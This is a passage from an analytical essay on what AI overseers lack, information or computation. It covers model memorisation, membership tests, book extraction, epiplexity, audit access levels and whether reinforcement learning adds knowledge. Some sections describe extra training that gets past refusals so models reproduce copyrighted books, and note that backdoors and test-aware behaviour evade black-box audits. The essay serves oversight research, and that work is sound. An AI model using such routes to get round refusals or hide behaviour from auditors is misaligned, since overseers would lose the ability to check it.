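This is the number of bits that M saves beyond what general patterns save. The researchers estimate it from the probabilities the two models give the passage. If the passage takes 300 bits to encode with R alone and 100 bits with M available as well, M has memorised 200 bits of it.

To find the most a model can store, researchers trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random tokens. Random tokens contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. As the researchers added sequences, the total a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

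The figure depends on the set-up. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits from invented facts. Depending on which of these rates applies, a 256-bit key would use the capacity of roughly 70 to 330 parameters. If rates from such small models hold at larger sizes, a model with a trillion parameters could store about 100 to 450 gigabytes. Frontier models therefore have ample room for private facts.

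Models may still fail to retain nonpublic material, because the rest of the training data takes up the same limited capacity. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bits per token, contains 2.5 terabytes of information, more than five times the higher capacity estimate. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text, the models memorised passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly replaced the details with general patterns. Once the dataset was large enough and free of duplicates, the models were hardly more likely to complete passages from their training data than passages they had never seen.

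Repetition helps models memorise facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. A model could easily fail to memorise a trial result that appears in only one memo.

### How membership tests work

A membership test is used to judge whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text and classifies it as training data if the prediction is better than some threshold. This can produce false positives, because a widely copied legal notice is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on that particular copy. It can also miss text that was in the training data, because a text that appeared once among trillions of tokens may be no easier to predict than a new one.

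Morris and colleagues measured how much less accurate the simple test becomes as the training set grows. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.96 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters when the training set had 19 million passages, and 0.55 when it had 171 million. Their formula predicts that the test does no better than guessing on a model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which they say is true of all contemporary models. If such a test finds no sign of a private document, that is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

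Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used a more sensitive test on 34 programming and technology books from O'Reilly Media. The publisher gives away the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, and charges for the rest. The researchers showed an OpenAI model each paragraph alongside three paraphrases written by another AI model, and asked it to pick the original. They repeated this with the four options in all 24 possible orders so that a bias toward the first option couldn't affect the result.

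They then averaged the results for each book and compared books published before the model's training cutoff with books published after it. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. A model that had trained on none of the books should score about 0.5. On paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 0.82, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54 and the smaller GPT-4o Mini 0.56. On the free text, GPT-4o scored 0.64.

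Comparing older with newer texts is a common source of error in these tests. Vocabulary and subjects change over time, so a test may detect a book's age rather than whether the model was trained on it. The quiz reduces this risk by comparing each paragraph only with paraphrases of itself. GPT-4o Mini provides a further check, because it scored near chance even though its training data ended in the same month as GPT-4o's. That check is imperfect, because a smaller model also memorises less.

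The study has other weaknesses. GPT-4o's score is based on only 24 books, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Two of the supposedly unseen books were contaminated. The score was higher on paywalled text than on free text, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared more closely matched passages, so they treat it as secondary. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, is affiliated with the publisher, which had no licensing agreement with OpenAI.

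The results make it fairly likely that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on some of these books. They show less about how the company obtained the books, because all of them were in LibGen, a large collection of pirated books, and passages may have been copied elsewhere on the web.

### Extracting books from commercial models

Getting a model to reproduce a long text is stronger evidence than a membership test, because hundreds of words in a row almost never match by chance. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried this with thirteen books and four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

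The best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of three other books, including George Orwell's *1984*. As expected, the method failed on a novel published after all four models' training data ended.

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers mainly chose books that an earlier study found another model had heavily memorised. They recovered none of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance, from any of the four models. But the book was in Books3, a widely copied collection of pirated books from which the researchers took all their reference texts.

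Refusals and filters can also hide what a model has stored. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 81 copyrighted books. Before any extra training, GPT-4o reproduced no run of more than 26 words. After extra training on books by other authors, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, counting every matching run of at least five words. Extra training on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the text came from pretraining.

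Coverage figures that count runs as short as five words exaggerate how much long text was copied. When the extra training used only Haruki Murakami's novels and the tests used other authors, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6% in runs of 50 or more. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

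Liu and colleagues then searched for the extracted passages in two collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. Yet 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen. The models probably learned from complete copies of the books, so someone who downloaded only ordinary web crawls would lack much of the text these models can reproduce.

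### Four kinds of nonpublic text

These studies show that models retain text from outside the open web, but anyone can buy the books. "Nonpublic" covers several situations, and the differences between them matter a great deal to an overseer.

Anyone who pays can read paywalled text. Access to thousands of journals would be expensive, and a subscription may not allow bulk copying, but an overseer who doubts a model's answer about a programming tool can buy the relevant O'Reilly book inexpensively.

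Developers also buy printed books and scan them. Anthropic has done this with millions of books, according to Liu and colleagues. Here, outsiders mainly lack the list of titles, the kind of information that xAI wants to protect.

Deleted web pages are harder to classify. Archives and older editions of Common Crawl keep many of them, and rival developers may have copies. If only one developer still has a copy, the page is in practice as inaccessible to everyone else as a private letter, even if thousands of people once read it.

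Never-published material includes users' chats, company memos, a newspaper's interview notes and records of how a professional worked through a task. It is the only kind that has been unavailable to every outsider from the start. An outsider who is willing to pay for it still needs the owner's agreement.

The O'Reilly study covers paywalled text and the extraction studies cover books on general sale, so none of them shows that a model contains a never-published fact. This is partly a limit of the method, because researchers confirm an extraction by comparing it with the original. If a model produced what looked like a confidential memo, an outsider without the original couldn't rule out that the model had made it up. Only the memo's owner, or a developer with a copy, could check. Outsiders' tests will therefore tend to find memorised text that other people already have.

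### How much private text is new

A defender of the view that models are compressed public data can reply that most private text restates public knowledge. A technical book explains software whose manual is online, and most people who ask a chatbot for a cover letter reveal nothing an employer would find surprising. On this view, nonpublic text mostly gives a model more examples of what public text already covers.

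That may well be true, but there is little evidence about the proportion. Liu and colleagues could not find the exact wording of 61% of passages on the web. But a web crawl may lack a novel's sentences and still contain a dozen summaries of its plot, so the share of missing facts is probably much lower. They also found that the three models, from three competing companies, reproduced the same books to very similar degrees, with correlations of at least 0.90. This suggests that the companies trained on many of the same books, which is consistent with xAI's concession that developers' datasets overlap.

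A more direct measurement could use the formula from Morris and colleagues. Someone could train the reference model R on public data alone, then count the bits of a private archive that R fails to predict but a model trained on the archive can predict. The count would still mix new facts with new wording, and the experiment would require access to the archive. None of these studies includes such an experiment.

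Opponents of the view that models are compressed public data don't need to show that a large share of the training text contains nonpublic information. If a developer licenses a trillion tokens of text and only one in 10,000 conveys something absent from the public record, that is still 100 million tokens, enough to fill 1,000 books.

A model may never memorize a fact that appears only once in its training data. But a secret fact can be repeated many times. Employees may discuss an unreleased product in thousands of internal messages, and hundreds of engineers at one company may paste the same undocumented error into a chatbot. If a developer trains on these messages, the fact appears often enough for its model to memorize it, even though it appears nowhere in the public record.

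## The case that the answer depends on the overseer

If a company never publishes a failed drug trial, outsiders don't have the result, and no amount of computing power can supply it. The company's own statisticians can open the file, so they have no gap. An auditor who receives the file among ten million others, with a week to read them, has the information but can't process it in time. The fact is the same in all three cases, so on this view, whether a gap is informational or computational depends on the overseer.

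Cryptographers have long worked with this idea. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, start by observing that what a party can compute alone depends on both its information and its computing power. In one of their examples, Alice sends Bob a string of random bits. Bob receives as much information as a message of that length can carry, but he can't compute anything new with it, because he could have produced random bits himself by tossing coins. In another, Alice sends Bob the prime factors of a large number that he already has. He receives no information, but he can now do calculations that he couldn't do before.

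### Why processing cannot add information

Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. It defines the mutual information I(W; X) as the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose W is some fact about the world, X is data about it, and Y is anything computed from X alone. The data-processing inequality states that

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

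Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a licence plate, but the sharpened picture can't contain more information about the plate than the blurred one. Kolmogorov complexity follows a similar rule. If a program f turns a file x into a new file, then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, so a short program can't turn a simple file into a complex one.

Taken literally, these rules imply that synthetic data is worthless, because a fixed computation produces it from a model, its prompts and a short random seed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and New York University, points out that synthetic data does improve models in practice.

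Self-play makes the puzzle harder. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, so the trained network has a very short description. But the network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any person.

An observer with unlimited computing power would not need AlphaZero's parameters. It could use minimax, a short program that follows every possible line of play to the end and works back to the best move. The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no real player can do it. The network therefore contains something new for any real observer, although an unlimited one could derive from the rules everything that AlphaZero learned.

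### Structure and noise under a time limit

To measure what a limited observer can learn, the Carnegie Mellon and New York researchers set a time limit T and consider only programs that can assign probabilities to the data within T steps. Each program P gives a two-part description of the data X. The first part is the program itself, which is |P| bits long, and the second is the data, coded with the program's predictions. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

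|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over the values that X might take. The researchers call the length of the best program the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|. They call the rest the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks like noise.

The table shows an invented example with 10,000 bits of data.

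| Program | Length in bits | Bits needed to code the data | Total | Within the time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 | Yes |
| Predict from common patterns | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | Yes |
| Simulate the source exactly | 300 | 100 | 400 | No |

The limited observer does best with the patterns, so the data has an epiplexity of 2,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 5,000 bits. Without the time limit, the observer does best with the simulation, and the figures for the same data fall to 300 and 100 bits.

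The researchers saw a change of this kind in an experiment with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on or off at each step according to a fixed rule. They trained models to predict the row after 64 steps. As the computing budget grew, models that predicted the final row directly did better and the estimated epiplexity rose, probably because the models were learning more of the moving patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain budget, models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better still, and epiplexity dropped. These models had probably learned to apply the simple rule. The researchers consider this case unusual and expect that, with natural data such as text, more computing power will reveal more structure at any realistic budget.

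A conditional version of the measure, S_T(Y | X), gives the program some material X without counting it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) illustrates this with a simulator of financial crises. A model that has only the simulated price movements has a lot to learn from them. If it also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same price movements can fall sharply.

The researchers designed epiplexity partly to help developers choose training data, but the conditional version also suits oversight. The time limit T represents an overseer's computing power, and the material after the bar represents what the overseer can access.

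### A short seed that looks like a million coin tosses

A pseudorandom generator is a fast, fixed program G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. It is secure if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from real coin tosses, except with negligible advantage ε(k). A polynomial-time test is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

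Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. There are only 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so there are at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. The output's Shannon entropy, which is the uncertainty of an observer with unlimited computing power, is therefore only 256 bits. For observers limited to polynomial time, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives a proof that

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c,

where U_k is a random seed and c is a constant. The epiplexity is at most c + nε(k). If ε(k) is small enough to ignore, the limited observer faces almost a million bits of apparent noise, or 125 kilobytes, and can learn almost no structure from it. The unlimited observer lacks only 32 bytes.

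The proof shows that a fast program with good predictions would break the generator. To save t bits on an n-bit string, a program must give that string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so it can do this for at most one in 2ᵗ of all n-bit strings, or one in 1,024 for a saving of ten bits. If the program saved ten bits on the generator's output noticeably more often than that, anyone could use it to tell the output from coin tosses, which the generator's security rules out. Adding up these bounds over every value of t shows that the program saves at most about two bits on average, plus nε(k).

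*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) proves a related result about learning. If a learner trains on the output of a secure generator and produces an efficiently computable model that fits that output at least as well as coin tossing does, the model must be almost identical to coin tossing.

An observer with limited computing power can therefore mistake missing computation for missing information. If someone replaced the million pseudorandom bits with the results of a million real coin tosses, no feasible test would reveal the change.

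An earlier theory also makes information depend on the observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family V of prediction functions that the observer is able to use. They define H_V(Y | X), the observer's uncertainty about Y given X, as the lowest average code length for Y that any function in the family can achieve. Usable information is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty:

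I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, these quantities are the same as Shannon's. If V is smaller, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with RSA. The encrypted text has almost no usable information for a reader who can only interpret ordinary language, and decrypting it creates some.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* criticises this definition for limiting the time an observer can spend using a predictor but not the time spent finding one. The paper also objects that the definition measures only what remains unpredictable, not how much structure the observer has learned.

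### Whether the distinction is empty

If no feasible test can tell the two gaps apart, a sceptic may conclude that the distinction is meaningless. Real overseers never have unlimited computing power, so it may seem pointless to ask what they would still lack if they had it.

Goldreich's *Pseudorandom Generators* (2008) describes a coin game that helps to answer this. Alice tosses a coin and Bob has to guess the result while it is in the air. Without instruments, he is right half the time. With instruments that record the coin's motion accurately, but no way to process the readings before it lands, he is still right only half the time. If he connects the instruments to a powerful computer, he may do much better. Without the instruments, the computer would have no readings to work from. Bob's guesses are equally poor whether he lacks readings or computing power, but he needs different equipment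 to improve them in each case.

Xu and colleagues' definitions can express this exactly. Suppose a model has the answer Y to some question and an overseer holds the material Z. The overseer's uncertainty is

H_V(Y | Z) = [H_V(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z)] + H(Y | Z).

The part in brackets is the computational gap, which shrinks to zero as V grows to include every function. The last term is Shannon's conditional entropy, and the overseer can reduce it only by getting more material. In the generator example, the overseer's million bits of uncertainty consist of about 999,744 bits of missing computation and 256 bits of missing information.

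Another experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows both parts in trained models. The researchers used a cellular automaton rule that scrambles its input thoroughly. They hid up to five of the starting cells and trained models to predict 32 cells after four steps. Guessing every cell at even odds would give a loss of 32 bits. With five cells hidden, training reduced the loss to five bits, one for each hidden cell, and larger models or more data didn't reduce it further. The computation needed to reach this floor grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the models were testing every combination of hidden values. Computation therefore removed 27 of the 32 bits, but removing the other five would have required seeing the hidden cells.

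The sceptic can still object that nobody will ever try 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so in practice the only way to predict the generator's output is to get the seed from someone who has it, just as with a secret fact. The objection is fair, because disclosure can close either kind of gap. But a computational gap can also close without the developer's help if computers become faster or mathematicians find a weakness in the generator, and neither of these would reveal the result of an unpublished trial.

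The two kinds of disclosure also differ in how far an overseer can check them. An overseer who has the output can check a disclosed seed by running the generator on it and comparing the results. The overseer can't check a disclosed trial result this way and needs some other reason to trust it.

So the distinction is real, but an overseer may be unable to tell which gap they face. A model's surprising answer could depend on a private document or on a long chain of reasoning from public ones, and the answer alone may not show which.

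The question has a single answer for an overseer who has all the public data and unlimited computing power, and supporters of the compression picture could reply that it already specifies this overseer. But real overseers, such as regulators and auditors, have far less computing power, and some also have access to nonpublic data.

### How access changes the gap

Auditors commonly describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access to include the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced the model. Its typical black-box investigator is an external regulator who sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "white-box" for access to the weights, architecture and activations (the intermediate numbers a model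 computes), and puts training data and source code in a separate category called "outside-the-box". An auditor with white-box access in this narrower sense may never have seen any of the developer's private training documents.

The table below therefore lists what the overseer actually has.

| What the overseer has | What more computing power could add | What would still require disclosure |
|---|---|---|
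| Answers only | Anything that follows from public data and the answers collected so far | The weights, and private facts that the answers don't reveal |
| Weights | Every answer the model would give, and any fact stored in it | Private material the model didn't retain, and the sources of what it did |
| Weights and training data | A comparison of what the model stores with the documents it learned from | The filters, graders and settings used in training |
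| Everything, including training code | A rerun of the training, with any ingredient changed | Facts that the developer never recorded |

Most outside overseers are in the top row. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or model internals. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some outside evaluators work inside the companies, however.

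Getting the weights makes a large difference to an overseer because these nonpublic files contain whatever the model has retained from all the other nonpublic ingredients. An overseer who has them has all the information needed to determine what the model would answer, apart from the random choices made in sampling each answer. Finding out much of what the model has retained then becomes a computational problem of extracting it from the weights.

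Fortnow compares the weights to "nonuniform advice", a term from complexity theory for a fixed string of extra help that a program receives along with its input. For a frontier model, this advice is about a trillion numbers. A developer who hands over the weights narrows both gaps by supplying private facts and the results of computation that the overseer lacked the resources to run.

Extraction can still be very hard. Fortnow describes a cipher that is easy to compute with advice containing the key, but learning to compute it from examples alone would break the cipher. If a model's weights contained such a key, an overseer with the weights would have all the information needed to recover it but might have no feasible way to find it among a trillion numbers. Other material is easier to extract. With only some extra training, Liu and colleagues got models to reproduce long passages of books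 that they had not produced before. But when a search finds nothing, the overseer can't tell whether the model lacks the fact or the search was too weak.

### Questions about the world and questions about the model

An overseer might ask whether a drug works, which is a question about the world. They might also ask whether a particular model would still recommend it if the user said they worked for the drug's manufacturer, which is a question about one set of weights. The same overseer could lack information for one of these questions and computation for the other.

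To judge a model's answer to a question about the world, an overseer can use evidence from any source and doesn't have to know how the model reached the answer. In mathematics and chess, anyone who has the axioms or the rules lacks only computation. With unlimited time, they could find any proof by trying every string of symbols. This is true even if the developer trained the model on a private library of proofs, because the proofs follow from public axioms. A nonpublic ingredient can therefore give a model a purely computational advantage.

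Some questions are about the model itself, such as whether it behaves differently when tested and whether it has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Asking the model is often not enough to answer them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

Public data isn't enough to answer these questions either, even if the developer used nothing else. Retraining on the same data with different random starting weights or a different architecture would produce a different model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* treats the description of these choices as a small overhead, and it is small in bits, since a random seed can take up only 64. But the answer to a question about one model's behaviour may depend on those choices. Two models trained on the same text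 might agree about most facts and still respond differently to an unusual prompt. An overseer could build a similar model from public data and use it to check claims about the world, but it would be weaker evidence about the model that people use.

The deployed model's answers can provide some of the missing information. Suppose its data and training code were public and only the 64-bit seed was secret. An overseer with unlimited computing power could train a model from every possible seed, then rule out those whose answers didn't match. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so identifying the seed would take at least 64 answers, and perhaps not many more if the overseer chose the questions well. With those answers, a real overseer would lack only the computing power to answer questions about this particular model, much as an observer who has seen a pseudorandom generator's output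 lacks only the computing power to find its seed.

Private training data makes this much harder. The 250 gigabytes of licensed text in the earlier example is two trillion bits, so the overseer might need up to two trillion yes-or-no answers to identify the model in the same way.

An overseer with the weights wouldn't need to identify the model. They could run it to see whether it would recommend the drug to the manufacturer's employee. They might also extract a statement that the drug had failed an unpublished trial. But the model could have learned that statement from a mistaken memo, so the overseer would still need the trial records to find out whether the drug works.

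## Whether human feedback and reinforcement learning add knowledge

A licensed archive contains text that outsiders lack. Post-training is harder to classify, because in reinforcement learning the model writes most of the text it learns from, and people or programs only score it. Supporters of the compression view can argue that the scores merely make a model use abilities it already had. If those abilities came from public text, an overseer still lacks only computation. Opponents can reply that a score may add a judgement or a fact from outside the model.

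### How choices and grades change a model

Training on preferences starts with a person who reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, r, instead of the next token. A standard formula, which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use in experiments at Google DeepMind, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person will prefer answer Y to answer Y′:

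P(Y preferred to Y′) = e^r(Y) / (e^r(Y) + e^r(Y′)).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the probability that a person prefers the first is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices more probable. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

Next, the language model writes pairs of answers and the reward model compares them. In the basic version of the DeepMind method, an answer with a 73% chance of winning gets a push of 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23 towards higher probability, and the other answer gets an equal push towards lower probability. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its recent average. People's choices affect the language model only through the reward model, which may generalise from them wrongly.

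If a program can check answers, the developer doesn't need a reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times and the software compares each grade with the group's average. If attempt i gets grade rᵢ, and the group's grades have mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, the attempt's weight is

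Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every grade equals the average and every weight is zero (a tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero). The model learns nothing from that problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. This is the main theoretical reason to think reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally.

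### How much the base model could already solve

To test this idea, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

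1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that a model solves only 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of counting as solved at k = 256.

Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning helps models find solutions they could already produce. They also found that distillation,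 which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can add new ways of reasoning.

Several later experiments support them. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not how the model represented arithmetic errors internally.

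Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from and split each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering more reliably, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. The true figure may be smaller, because a starting model that failed eight times might have succeeded with more attempts. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, 3.5% still counted as newly solved after Yang resampled the models or read their answers. However, the starting models could already reason at length, and distillation had widened their abilities, so some outside knowledge could have entered at that earlier stage.

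The evidence for the crossover that Yue and colleagues reported is weaker than it first appeared. Base models tend to write longer answers and run out of tokens more often, which distorts the comparison. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) retested nine public models at standard token limits and found no statistically secure crossover in any of them after correcting for multiple tests. On 1,060 new problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, but two with 7 billion did not.

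The losses in the small models came from the 2–3% of problems on which training had made them consistently give a wrong answer. The base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, one of the small models solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second. An average over all problems hides such differences, so a fall in pass@k doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new.

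Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why the average tends to fall. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. More training on the problem can barely raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chance of solving other problems. When they trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even under ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable.

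### Thirteen trained numbers

Researchers can also gauge what training adds by measuring how much of the model has to change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Training could adjust only 13 extra numbers (26 bytes at 16 bits each), which fixed random matrices spread across the model's layers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, raised it only to 83%.

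The researchers suggest that supervised training wastes the limited space on irrelevant details of the worked solutions. The reinforcement learning run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, for 90,000 grades in total. At one bit per grade at most, the grades could have supplied up to 11 kilobytes, but everything the run added to the model fits into 208 bits (26 bytes).

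This is strong evidence that the model already had most of the skills it needed for these problems. But the 208 bits are only what someone would need if they already had the base model. They exclude what the base model learned in pretraining and in its developer's post-training, and an "Instruct" model has already had a good deal of post-training.

The starting score also depends on the set-up. In a second comparison in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and a version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from how the test prompts the model and reads its answers. The gain on harder problems is more convincing. Across six benchmarks, including GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% when training could change every weight.

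Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, training may have worked partly by helping the model recall familiar solutions. A Llama model from Meta hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. The researchers tested only mathematics and say the result may not extend to science or creative writing.

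The size of an update doesn't indicate where its information came from. Even a 26-byte update could contain a secret, because it is almost as long as a 256-bit encryption key. But in this experiment the problems and their answers were public, so an overseer with the base model could repeat the training.

### Borrowing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the text written by a base model with 4 billion parameters with that of a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the base model scored 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%.

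They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%.

The base model can carry out most of the steps in a solution once something puts it on the right path. But the trained model chooses each replacement after processing everything written so far, and it supplies about 250 of the 6,217 tokens in an average combined answer. Even that small share might improve the answers a lot, just as a student might do much better in an exam if a tutor could replace every 25th word.

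Other tests in the study replaced the trained model's word choices with simple rules. Starting with "Alright" and then using the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement gave a score of 14.7%. A fixed rule for inserting "Wait", a word the trained model uses often, reduced the score to 4.5%. The trained model had therefore learned something useful about which word to write and where, which these rules couldn't replace.

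With 256 attempts per problem, the combination also solved more problems (67.5%) than the trained model (61.4%) or the base model (61.6%). The trained model's own score at 256 attempts therefore understates the value of the choices it learned to make. Zhang and colleagues add that this doesn't prove training created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

The token study used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the 13-parameter study also used small models. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy with one attempt kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* describes the first phase as unlocking abilities that were dormant after pretraining, but a model that was learning new abilities would show the same rise.

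### Problems the base model never solved

The most striking contrary result comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text-based programming language for the game and new puzzles, so a model could not have seen either in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

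The model learned nothing from ordinary pass-or-fail training, as the GRPO formula predicts. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it went on to solve the whole family of puzzles.

Sun and colleagues cite an earlier project with similar results, ProRL, in which prolonged reinforcement learning helped a model with puzzles that its base model handled badly. But a ProRL model is also one of the two small models that did worse than their base model in Chen Yang's tests, so the same training can extend a model's abilities in one area and narrow them in another.

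A sceptic may say that the base model must have had the necessary pieces and only had to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment like this, in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model the functions f and g separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to compute f(g(x)), which earlier training had left out. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result, in which reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to solve chains of problems only if earlier training had included some two-part chains.

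The claim that a model "already had the pieces" is also empty if it means only that the model would eventually produce a correct solution given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program writing random tokens would eventually produce every correct solution. A model that fails hundreds of times before training and almost always succeeds afterwards has learned something in any ordinary sense.

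Sometimes the new ability comes from another model. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts or had barely solved. In each of three rounds, a teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the researchers then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. An overseer would need access to the teacher or its solutions to repeat this.

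Training on the Manufactoria puzzles required no such teacher, because a program graded the answers by fixed rules. The researchers released their code, so an overseer with the base model, the puzzles and enough computing power could produce the same skill. The skill was new to the model, but it created only a computational gap, much like AlphaZero's skill at chess.

### A fact that pass@k cannot detect

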